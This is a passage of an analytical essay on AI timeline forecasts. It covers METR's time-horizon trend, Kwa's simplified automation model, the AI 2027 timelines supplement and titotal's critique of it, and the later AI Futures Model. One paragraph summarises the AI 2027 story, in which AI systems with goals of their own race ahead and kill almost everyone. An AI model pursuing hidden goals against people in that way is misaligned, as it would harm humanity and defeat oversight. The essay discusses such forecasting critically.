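The forecast also depends on where the line starts. Extending the 2025 paper's trend from o3's 110 minutes gives about five hours for February 2026, less than half of the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6. The table starts from the measured figure, so its slowest row reaches a work-month more than a year before the paper's estimate of mid-2029, even though the doubling time is almost the same. A forecaster who thinks Opus 4.6 was a lucky result, or that its 12 hours is partly measurement error, should start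 lower.

The required success rate matters about as much as the trend. Starting from an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, it takes 7.2 doublings to reach a work-month. That would happen in November 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and in December 2029 if it doubles every 196 days. Redwood Research's forecast, described earlier, used 80% reliability, while many others use 50%. Neither figure is obviously right, since some work is worth handing over only if the AI almost never fails.

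David Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper, called the trend "extremely robust" in an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). That fairly describes the past data, in which horizons grew several thousandfold. Thomas Kwa, the paper's joint lead author, was more cautious about the future. In a 2026 list of the method's limits for METR, he wrote that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught" because nobody has defined the tasks precisely enough. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most month-long projects involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do one with no feedback at all. METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person, so its data can't be used to tell which is true.

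### Evidence or a check on a wider view

In 2025, critics complained that AI 2027 used model inputs picked to suit intuition. In an online discussion of the complaint, one commenter offered METR's trend as better evidence because METR had measured performance and fitted a line with few free choices, so the result did not depend on anyone's existing beliefs about timelines. He suggested that an AI able to complete a year-long research project could reasonably count as having automated AI research.

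Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed. METR's tasks are well specified, with tests for success more or less written in advance, whereas much of research consists of deciding what to do and judging whether it worked. He said that other kinds of work, such as forecasting, writing or graphic design, would give drastically different curves. Inferring that AI research will be automated in the year the trend reaches year-long tasks therefore requires many further assumptions about how general AI will be and how far skill at METR's tasks carries over to other work. Someone who already holds a detailed view on those questions can use the trend to check it. Habryka did not think the trend was enough on its own, and he noted that it had few data points.

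Later measurements support him on the level of the horizon. METR found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer for software tasks whose results are easy to check. Its author had expected a gap of about four times. Twenty times the Opus 4.6 horizon is 240 hours, so the horizon on those tasks may already exceed a work-month. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and an AI's success at them, although price should roughly track the time a job takes.

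The slope holds up better, since METR reports similar exponential growth in other domains, though from different starting levels. In the 2025 paper, AI systems did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with changing conditions or limited resources, but improved at about the same rate on messy and tidy ones. Another participant in the discussion said it would be strange for AI to outperform people at many kinds of long task while research remained unautomated. But none of METR's tasks is as messy as running a research programme, and if Naam is right that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, the slope is misleading too.

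The commenter is right that METR's measurements are independent of forecasters' intuitions, so they can change a forecaster's beliefs. A forecaster who expected progress to stall in 2025 would have been wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR writes that a month of new results made her January 2026 predictions for software engineering look much too conservative. Habryka's objection applies to the next step, going from a time horizon to a date for automated research, which depends on the forecaster's own assumptions.

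Readers can make that step in very different ways. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argues that important new ideas take at least a month and perhaps as long as a doctorate. It concludes from METR's 2025 plot that human-level AI might arrive in the 2030s, "which happens to be about my personal median", and that the plot contradicts AI 2027. If a doctorate takes five working years, it is about six doublings longer than a work-month, a difference of more than three years at the METR paper's pace. The plot doesn't show which of the two lengths an AI needs to match, so the choice between them could have followed the writer's existing view.

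### A simpler timelines model

Kwa's own timeline model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), does not use time horizons. He started from the AI Futures Project's much larger model, which does use them, but objected that its predicted date depended too heavily on how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Varying that input alone could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the input precisely.

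His model follows two quantities. *S* is the efficiency of AI software, and *f* is the fraction of AI research and development that AI can do:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1−*β*)

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E* / (*C* × *S*))^*v*)

In the first equation, software improves faster with more human labour (*L*) or more computing power (*C*). As in Davidson's model, *L* is divided by 1 − *f* because people concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do. The exponents *α* and *ζ* determine how much labour and computing power contribute, and a larger *β* makes further improvements harder to find.

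In the second equation, the fraction of work automated rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, *C* × *S*, grows. The fraction is one-half when effective compute equals *E*, and it approaches 100% but never reaches it. The larger *v* is, the less progress AI needs to automate more of the work.

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, and Kwa's has eight:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5x a year |
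| Fraction of AI research automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the contribution, *α* / (*α* + *ζ*) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total contribution, *α* + *ζ* | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further improvement, *β* | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slower |

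Kwa calls these "basically educated guesses", which he took from other timeline models and from asking around. In his Monte Carlo simulation, the median date for 99% automation was 2032 (he gives both mid-year and year-end). By 2035, research output had typically risen 300- to 3,000-fold.

The one-line formula comes close to this date. At the midpoints of the ranges, going from 37.5% automation to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute, and growth starts at 5 × 2.6 = 13x a year:

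log(2,000,000) / log(13) = 5.7 years

or late 2031. With the fastest automation in Kwa's range the gap shrinks to about 2,100-fold and the date to the start of 2029. With the slowest, the gap is two billion-fold and the date is mid-2034. So the result depends heavily on how quickly progress in AI turns into automated work, which is the step that Habryka said METR's trend leaves open. Kwa's own sensitivity analysis also picks out this input, along with *β*, as the ones that matter most.

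Several of his assumptions are deliberately cautious, including that capabilities never grow superexponentially and that AI never automates all of the research. He concluded from this and from variations on the larger model that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. The conclusion depends heavily on that exception, because much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether progress will hit a wall. The model's agreement with others also adds little evidence, since it uses their structure and many of their guesses. It does show that the larger model can produce a date in the early 2030s without most of its 33 inputs or its assumption about accelerating horizons.

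Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and wrote that he did not put much weight on the exact dates, because he had not thought hard about the inputs. He wanted to test the model on earlier years, but AI did so little of the research before 2025 that there is almost nothing to test it against. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the model as one researcher's work and a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so readers should not take 2032 as METR's forecast.

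## The AI 2027 timelines forecast

METR's trend became the starting point for the most disputed timeline model of 2025, which accompanied AI 2027, a story the AI Futures Project published that April. The story describes, month by month, how a leading American company automates its programming in early 2027. The company's AI systems then improve one another until, within about a year, they far surpass people at every kind of mental work. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China with AI systems that have goals of their own, and the systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people survive.

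Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen worked on the story full time, and Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The group also published five research supplements on timelines, computing power, the speed of progress after automation ("takeoff"), the goals of AI systems, and security. The group says almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

In *Timelines Forecast*, the AI 2027 supplement that contains the timelines model, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) each estimated when a leading company would first have a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI system that does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and is efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied a third set of estimates.

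### Extending the time horizon

Time-horizon extension, the simpler of the supplement's two methods, extrapolates METR's trend to the point where AI can complete tasks as long as those a superhuman coder must be able to do. It then adds time for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracts the lead of a company's private systems over its released ones. Brackets show 80% ranges.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Where it came from |
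|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| First doubling | 4.5 months (2.5–9) | 4.5 months (2.5–9) | Judgement between several measured trends |
| Horizon required | 10 work-years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 work-months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgement |
| Growth is exponential | 45% | 50% | Judgement |
| Growth is superexponential | 45% | 40% | Judgement |
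| Growth is slower than exponential | 10% | 10% | Judgement |
| Making the coder fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5–30) | 4 months (0.5–30) | Past price falls, then adjusted |
| Lead of private systems | 1.2 months (0.25–6) | 1.2 months (0.25–6) | Judgement |

The forecasters took only the starting horizon directly from a measurement. For the doubling time, they had METR's figures of seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, as well as a figure of 2.5 months from another set of programming tasks, and they chose 4.5 months.

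The horizons Jurkovic and Lifland required differ by a factor of 80. Jurkovic thought an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little human help. Lifland started from six months of real work by the best engineers, then raised this to ten years on METR's tasks. He reasoned that METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real work, and that the people METR timed were less expert than a top company's engineers and did not know the code. He admitted that the upper end of his range, 1,200 years, sounded high.

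In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The main argument for this is that a person who can do a one-month task needs few new skills for a two-month task, whereas going from one-day to two-day tasks requires more. The forecasters were unsure whether this applies to AI. In August 2026, Lifland told the interviewer Daniel Filan in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* why he had given the two patterns nearly equal weight. He had thought that growth should probably be superexponential, but he knew of little evidence for it and many people disagreed.

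The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. The simulation starts with a small speed-up and raises it as AI gets closer to the milestone. Algorithms account for half of AI progress in the model and computing power for the rest, so an 8.5-fold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast. The speed-up applies in every simulated future, so progress accelerates even in the "exponential" case.

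### Benchmarks and gaps

The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program that trains an AI. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks and estimated when AI would reach an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. The best AI had scored about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2, reached 1.5 in 2026.

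An AI that does well on RE-Bench could still be far from a superhuman coder, because its tasks are short and automatically scored, and they require little knowledge of a large codebase. The forecasters divided the remaining distance into seven gaps and estimated how many months each would take at the 2024 rate of progress. The simulation then shortened the total to account for faster research.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
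|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland gave this method much more weight than time-horizon extension. He preferred to estimate each difference between tests and real work separately rather than raise the required horizon to cover them all. But most of the gap estimates were guesses about systems that nobody had built. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that working without automatic scores would add 1 to 18 months, and multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real tasks are harder to judge. He then took 10% to 50% of the result because closing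 the earlier gaps would already have made some of the same progress. He asked an AI system to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the answer because it seemed roughly right.

One objection to the whole approach, raised in *Comments on AI 2027*, is that people have poor intuitions about which abilities a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A reply in the same discussion says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what a superhuman coder would need, but accepts that the history is a reason for caution. The forecasters allow for undiscovered gaps in the row for "anything else", and FutureSearch's allowance is almost three times as large as Lifland's.

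### The models' dates and the forecasters' dates

The supplement presents the results of both methods beside all-things-considered forecasts. These are the median dates for a superhuman coder as of April 2025:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

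Every forecaster's own median was later than the models' dates. The models exclude slowdowns from war, government intervention or supply problems. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, an article by the FutureSearch forecasters, says they added about a year because governments might step in and AI companies might stumble or might not prioritize a superhuman coder.

The forecasters used the same framework but reached dates five years apart, so the framework did not determine the date. Their personal views also differed by five years.

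### The 45-month limit

The superexponential case has a property that is easy to miss in the description. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The total time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months

As *n* increases, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The 45 months start in March 2025, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, and an AI would by then have passed any threshold a forecaster could choose. Roodman's equation similarly gives infinite output in 2047.

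The table gives the time needed to reach several thresholds from 15 minutes, before any speed-up in research.

| Horizon required | Doublings | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 work-years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
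| Any length at all | Unlimited | Never | 45 months |

The disagreement between Jurkovic and Lifland about the threshold changes the forecast by 28 months if growth is exponential, but by only eight if it is superexponential. Raising the threshold further, to 1,200 years, adds another four months in the superexponential case. For a forecaster who accepts superexponential growth, the level of capability required of a superhuman coder therefore has little effect on the forecast.

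The date depends instead on how long the first doubling takes and how quickly the doublings shorten. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the limit would be 90 months, and reaching Lifland's threshold would take 51. With a 15% reduction, the limit would be 30 months, and reaching the threshold would take 28. The April simulations used a range for the first doubling time but fixed the reduction at 10% in every run, and the supplement gave no reason for that figure.

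With Lifland's median inputs and the small adjustments for cost and private systems, the April version of the research speed-up brings the dates for a superhuman coder further forward. The superexponential path's date moves from mid-2028 to late 2026, and the exponential path's from mid-2031 to mid-2028. Lifland's published median from the simulations, August 2027, lies between the two new dates.

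### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the supplement. One of its main complaints was that the forecast barely depends on what AI can do now. A reader named Peter Johnson had tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely year for a superhuman coder hardly changed, and the median moved only from 2027 to 2035.

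The starting point is now 60 billion times lower, which adds about 36 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would take more than 13 years, but in the superexponential case with Jurkovic's threshold, they add 15 months.

A tenfold correction to METR's figure would delay the exponential path by 15 months, but the superexponential path to Lifland's threshold by less than three months. The only input taken directly from a measurement therefore has little effect on the superexponential path, while the 10% reduction, which is a judgment, can move the date by years.

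The curve also behaves strangely at long horizons. In a later comment, titotal calculated that the horizon would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, and asked what could cause this. Computing power, data and staff barely change in five weeks, and the model includes AI's acceleration of research separately.

Another objection was that METR's data could not justify this curve over others. The critique fitted the data with two accelerating curves that had three adjustable numbers each, and the fits were almost equally good. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months of work. To show how much freedom a modeller has, titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust, and endorsed none of them:

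| Assumption | Reaches 1.5 work-months | Reaches 10 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's median inputs, with faster research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential growth at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
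| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

Later measurements have not settled whether the exponential or the superexponential pattern is right. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, eleven months after the forecast's starting date. If research does not speed up, the supplement's exponential path gives 82 minutes for that month and its superexponential path gives 95. The measured figure is slightly below both, and measurement error is larger than the difference between the two paths. They will be much further apart by August 2027, when the exponential path gives about 22 hours and the superexponential path about 225 hours.

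The critique also identified a problem with the research speed-up formula. When applied to past years, the formula implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster than it would have been without them.

For the second method, titotal pointed out that the simulation used each forecaster's own date range for when AI would reach a RE-Bench score of 1.5, and never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The supplement listed these ranges, but a reader could easily think they came from the fitted curve.

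The group had also publicised a graph of METR's data with a superexponential curve reaching a superhuman coder in 2027. Alexander called the curve "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo plotted a new AI system's result on the graph as weak evidence for the forecast. But the model had not produced the curve. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The original version of the graph also left out the two oldest AI systems and gave the latest one a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. The match between new data and the graph therefore did not test the model.

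### Replies and corrections

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model. Lifland had checked it against simulated runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and it did not match them.

They also withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth. The supplement had claimed that companies now release AI systems sooner after training them, and that allowing for this would make the trend look more like acceleration. As titotal explained, it makes the trend look less like acceleration. If a company held back an older system for seven months and a newer one for only one, the gap between finishing the two was six months longer than their release dates suggest.

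The forecasters said it was plausible that the model should not include the RE-Bench step, because it was partly left over from a version they built before METR published its trend. However, they defended their choice of ceiling for RE-Bench scores. When titotal fitted a curve without assuming a ceiling, the curve levelled off at about the score AI had already reached, although METR's reference solutions score 1.0. A curve that rules out scores people have already achieved is clearly wrong, so the forecasters had to estimate a ceiling somehow.

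When Johnson raised the nanosecond test, Lifland conceded that the model behaved unreasonably for very short starting horizons. He said he would have given superexponential growth a much lower probability if AI systems could do only tiny tasks, so anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change that probability. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the measured horizon affects the forecast mainly through Lifland's judgement about the growth pattern, which the simulation does not calculate.

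He continued to defend superexponential growth itself. He argued that extending the time horizon from 100 to 1,000 years is probably much easier than extending it from one day to ten. In the AXRP interview he added that AI should eventually be better than people at keeping a long project on course. Its success rate would then no longer fall as tasks get longer, so its horizon would be infinite, which only superexponential growth can reach. These arguments support acceleration at some point, but not a particular rate or a 2025 start.

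Johnson also accused the forecasters of counting evidence twice. They cited METR's finding of faster growth since 2024 as evidence for superexponential growth. But they also assumed in their model that AI was already speeding up research, which alone might explain the faster growth. Lifland correctly replied that the two effects are distinct, but one acceleration in the data cannot fully support both.

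Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, in response to Johnson's comments. Superexponential growth now began immediately in only 25% of runs, and it became more likely to start as the horizon lengthened. The largest change gave research stronger diminishing returns, so that each doubling of total effort yields the same amount of progress. The median from time-horizon extension moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median from benchmarks and gaps from December 2028 to March 2030. Even so, the revised models gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

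In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo had not looked closely at the criticism of the research speed-up, and said its effect seemed intuitively reasonable. By December 2025, the forecasters had found more errors, including a bug in the speed-up formula. If AI makes algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives, the code gave a factor of 3.06 at the halfway point instead of the intended 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug changed the median by about nine months. The intended formula would also have avoided the implausible result for 2022, because its speed-up shrinks towards nothing in earlier years and never becomes a slowdown.

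*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a longer reply by the forecasters, gives the combined effect of the fixes that titotal and Johnson prompted. Lifland's median from time-horizon extension moved from August 2027 to November 2029, a delay of 27 months in a date that was originally 28 months away. The forecasters accept that the first version had "a few outright errors" but reject the conclusion that the model was bad.

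Lifland's personal forecast for AGI also moved later, partly because of these corrections. If he had chosen inputs only to fit a fixed belief, he could have adjusted other inputs to keep the old date.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether a weak model is worth having. The forecasters argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. They called theirs the least bad timeline model available and invited others to improve on it. According to titotal, people shouldn't base decisions on a model unless it has strong theoretical support or has done well against existing data, and should instead make plans that work under extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the technical criticisms but argues that titotal is much too confident in this conclusion. Extreme uncertainty also includes the possibility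 of a superhuman coder in 2027, so the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to.

### Which came first

Kokotajlo talked to Lifland in mid-2025 to reconstruct why the story is set in 2027, then gave his account in an online discussion. The group chose that year because it was his median for AGI when they began writing in early 2024. He had based the median partly on arguments about how much AI would gain from more training on long tasks, and partly on a "very crude, handwavy version" of what later became the benchmarks and gaps model.

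According to Lifland's interview with Filan, Kokotajlo thought at the time that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, and that companies had done little to train for those. He also knew of no benchmark that seemed likely to last beyond 2027. The group cannot have drawn on the time-horizon method when it chose 2027, because METR published its trend about a year later, in March 2025.

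Later modelling and new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median to 2028 before the story came out. The group considered setting the story a year later but decided this would take a lot of work without changing its implications. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten it if the model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that Kokotajlo had moved his timeline to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo corrected him in the comments about the order of events.

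Habryka, who had been involved in producing AI 2027, gave the model a smaller role, describing the forecast as a method that "sanity-checked that our worldview is not in obvious contradiction" with reasonable assumptions. He argued that people who forecast something this complicated rely on a mental picture that has to fit far more facts than a formal model can include. He compared the forecast to a rough calculation in a blog post, used to show that an idea isn't completely crazy. He acknowledged that the authors might disagree, but thought that if so, they were confused about where their own beliefs came from.

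Kokotajlo replied that this was "somewhat accurate" but undersold the supplements. He went through them one by one:

| Supplement | Its effect on the story, according to Kokotajlo |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The group put its results directly into the story |
| Goals of AI systems | Early versions determined which goals the AI systems have |
| Takeoff | Set the milestones and research speed-ups, but served mostly as a sanity check |
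| Security | Confirmed that a theft of the AI was likely, and informed details |
| Timelines | A crude version helped to suggest 2027; the later version left the date alone |

Lifland gave a similar account in August 2026. He said the group had done much of the computing forecast early and carried it over into the story, where changing a few figures was easy. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story by a year would have meant rewriting much of it. He described those two supplements as mainly "just an explanation of our reasoning". The timelines forecast therefore mostly tested and expressed a date the group had already chosen.

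Habryka's description fits the date in the story better than it fits the authors' beliefs. Kokotajlo moved his median by a year in significant part because of the model. Lifland said his median had also moved, first earlier and then later, though METR's new trend had influenced him too.

The model was not a very demanding sanity check. Kokotajlo's condition for rewriting the story was that 2027 turn out to be implausible. The model was very unlikely to show this, because Lifland had given a 45% probability to a curve that reaches every possible threshold by the end of 2028 even without faster research. A better test is to remove this disputed curve. Lifland reported that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 then falls a good deal but stays above 10%, if one accepts the rest of the model. That supports treating 2027 as possible but gives little reason to call it the most likely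 year.

### What readers thought the model had done

Many readers assumed that the group had calculated 2027 and then written a story around it. One participant in the discussions said that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn otherwise. The website did not claim that the model had generated the story, but the participant thought it should have said plainly that the model had not.

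Another commenter had assumed from the start that the supplement was mostly intuition, but thought it mattered that others had not. Experienced forecasters provide some evidence when they feel that a date is about right and can find curves to match, but they provide a different and usually stronger kind when they extend well-measured trends without adjusting them. The commenter thought the publicity had led readers to expect the stronger kind, especially when Alexander and others cited the length of the research as a reason to take the story seriously.

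Lifland mostly agreed with the distinction, but pointed out that METR's data gave the forecast some empirical support and that no one can predict AGI from simple extrapolation alone. He had tried not to tune the inputs to his existing views but had probably done so unintentionally to some extent, and he accepted that having so many free choices was a reason to distrust the result. In the group's defence, he noted that on its website the group had called the scenario a best guess, informed by trends and war games among other things. The supplement also included three sets of forecasts side by side, which showed how much the answer depended on who chose the inputs. He agreed that people could misread the appeals to the amount of research.

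The timelines model was a supplement to the AI 2027 story, and a member of the team estimated that it received about 5% as much effort as the story. Dozens of people commented on drafts of the story, but almost none of them looked at the model, and no reviewer raised the problems that titotal later found.

Lifland had not thought of adding a prominent warning, perhaps because it seemed obvious to him that any AGI forecast depends on intuitive estimates. When the commenter suggested one, he hesitated because he worried that people unused to this kind of forecasting would dismiss the model as useless, though he added that this worry might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025, eight months after publication, the forecasters added a disclaimer to the supplement's summary. They wrote that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and that they consider this unavoidable because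 there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

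## The AI Futures Model and its authors' own forecasts

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the timelines model behind AI 2027 with a larger one, the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's inputs, the new model's date for the superhuman coder was about five years later than the old model's. The new model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff while using 5% of the company's computing power. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, which must also match the company's best engineer at 30 times the speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their personal forecasts beside the model's output and revised both during 2026.

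### Measuring the trend in effective compute

The new model still starts from METR's trend, but the time horizon now grows with effective compute instead of with time. In his AXRP interview, Lifland explained that spending on chips and the number of researchers cannot keep growing at recent rates for more than a few years, so a trend that depends on them should eventually slow. AI that does part of the research would tend to speed the trend up.

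Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles every four months. Each doubling then requires a third of an order of magnitude of effective compute. If growth slows to threefold a year, a doubling takes more than eight months. If AI speeds up research enough to raise growth to a hundredfold a year, a doubling takes two months.

In this model, superexponential growth of the time horizon also depends on effective compute. If each doubling of the horizon needs 10% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 orders of magnitude. A company would reach that point in 3.3 years if its effective compute grew tenfold a year, and in about seven years if it grew threefold. If the reduction is 1%, the horizon becomes infinite after 33 orders of magnitude, so its growth is exponential for practical purposes.

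Lifland gave superexponential growth a 90% probability in the new model, twice what he gave it in the AI 2027 forecast. To choose the size of the reduction, he estimated how hard some increases in horizon would be compared with others, without seeing what reduction his answers implied. He then picked a value that roughly fitted those answers, with a little weight on matching past data. This procedure kept his preferred date from influencing the input, but the input is still an intuition about tasks far longer than any METR has tested. It also has a large effect on the forecast. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, switching from superexponential to exponential growth moves the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034.

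### The horizon an automated coder needs

The model also needs a threshold, the time horizon at which an AI could replace the coders. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate was three years of work at 80% reliability. Lifland's was 125 years, although he had required only ten for the superhuman coder in the AI 2027 forecast. Their forecast dates for the automated coder were only about a year apart, partly because superexponential growth lengthens the time horizon very quickly once it is already long.

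One argument for such growth comes from a simple picture that the forecasters cited in a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog. A person and an AI work on the same task, and each scores more points the longer they work. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but it gains less from each further hour. The person catches up after

time horizon = AI's head start / (person's gain per hour − AI's gain per hour)

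If an AI starts ten points ahead of a person but gains one point an hour while the person gains two, the person catches up after ten hours, so the AI's horizon is ten hours. If the AI's gain rises to 1.5 points an hour, its horizon is 20 hours, and at 1.75 it is 40. Each doubling takes half the improvement of the one before, and once the AI gains as much per hour as the person, its horizon is infinite.

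A physicist in the discussion objected that METR has not measured how an AI's score rises as it works for longer. Research on this finds that extra computation helps less and less and eventually stops helping. He also argued that an AI does not need an infinite horizon to surpass people. A software engineer does perhaps ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman. He suspected that one-month tasks might be enough. The horizon could then keep growing exponentially, as chess programs have kept improving long after they beat every human player.

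His alternative leads to about the same date as his forecast. Steady doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 70-minute horizon reaches one month of work in mid-2028. Kokotajlo's median was also mid-2028 by April 2026, with superexponential growth and a threshold 12 times higher. In December, he had doubted that he should keep the same threshold if he switched to exponential growth, because the meaning of a given horizon would change too.

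Another reader questioned the threshold because METR gives AI systems only basic tools. The reader argued that an AI company would build better ones, perhaps with the AI's help, so a lower measured horizon might be enough. The forecasters replied that lowering the threshold a bit for this reason would be reasonable, but that they had not thought the effect important enough to estimate.

### Diminishing returns and experiments

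In the AI 2027 model, improvements to software never became harder to find, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The forecasters say they had not realised they were assuming this.

Suppose researchers double their effort every year and the efficiency of AI software is proportional to all the research done so far. Efficiency then also doubles every year, so ten doublings take ten years. If AI permanently doubles the research effort, the same ten doublings take five years on the old assumption. With diminishing returns they take nine, because the extra effort soon uses up the easier improvements and the pace falls back to one doubling a year.

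The new model also accounts for the computing power researchers need to test their ideas by training AI systems. A company with ten times as many programmers but the same number of chips would soon have programmers waiting for results. In Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the model, at the midpoint of his inputs, ten times as much labour makes software improve only about 1.6 times as fast. The AI 2027 model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so automating labour had a much larger effect.

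### Where the five years came from

With Lifland's median inputs, the AI 2027 model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the horizon grew superexponentially. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the difference as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New values for inputs, mostly about how the horizon grows | About 1 year |
| Less speed-up of research before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
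| Slower growth in a company's computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | About 1 year |

The comparison uses the old model's superexponential version because Lifland's median inputs for the new model are also superexponential. With the old model's exponential version, which gave September 2028, the difference would be 3.25 years.

New measurements explain little of the shift. About 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old inputs implied, and the forecasters note that this excludes Claude Opus 4.5's strong result on the 50% time horizon. The two-year item came from the unnoticed assumption about diminishing returns and from lower estimates of how much AI would help research before it could do all the coding. About half of the difference in those estimates came from the bug in the AI 2027 code, and the rest from a deliberate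 choice that was more optimistic than the new model.

The group wrote that improvements to the modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. This is sensible, since people who find an error in a calculation should correct it without waiting for new data. It also means that the first model's date was weak evidence. Anyone who had shifted their forecast towards 2027 because of that model should have reversed most of the shift when the errors were found.

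### Lifland's adjustments

Lifland also adjusted the new output. With his inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, which he moved to mid-2032. He moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085 and gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027.

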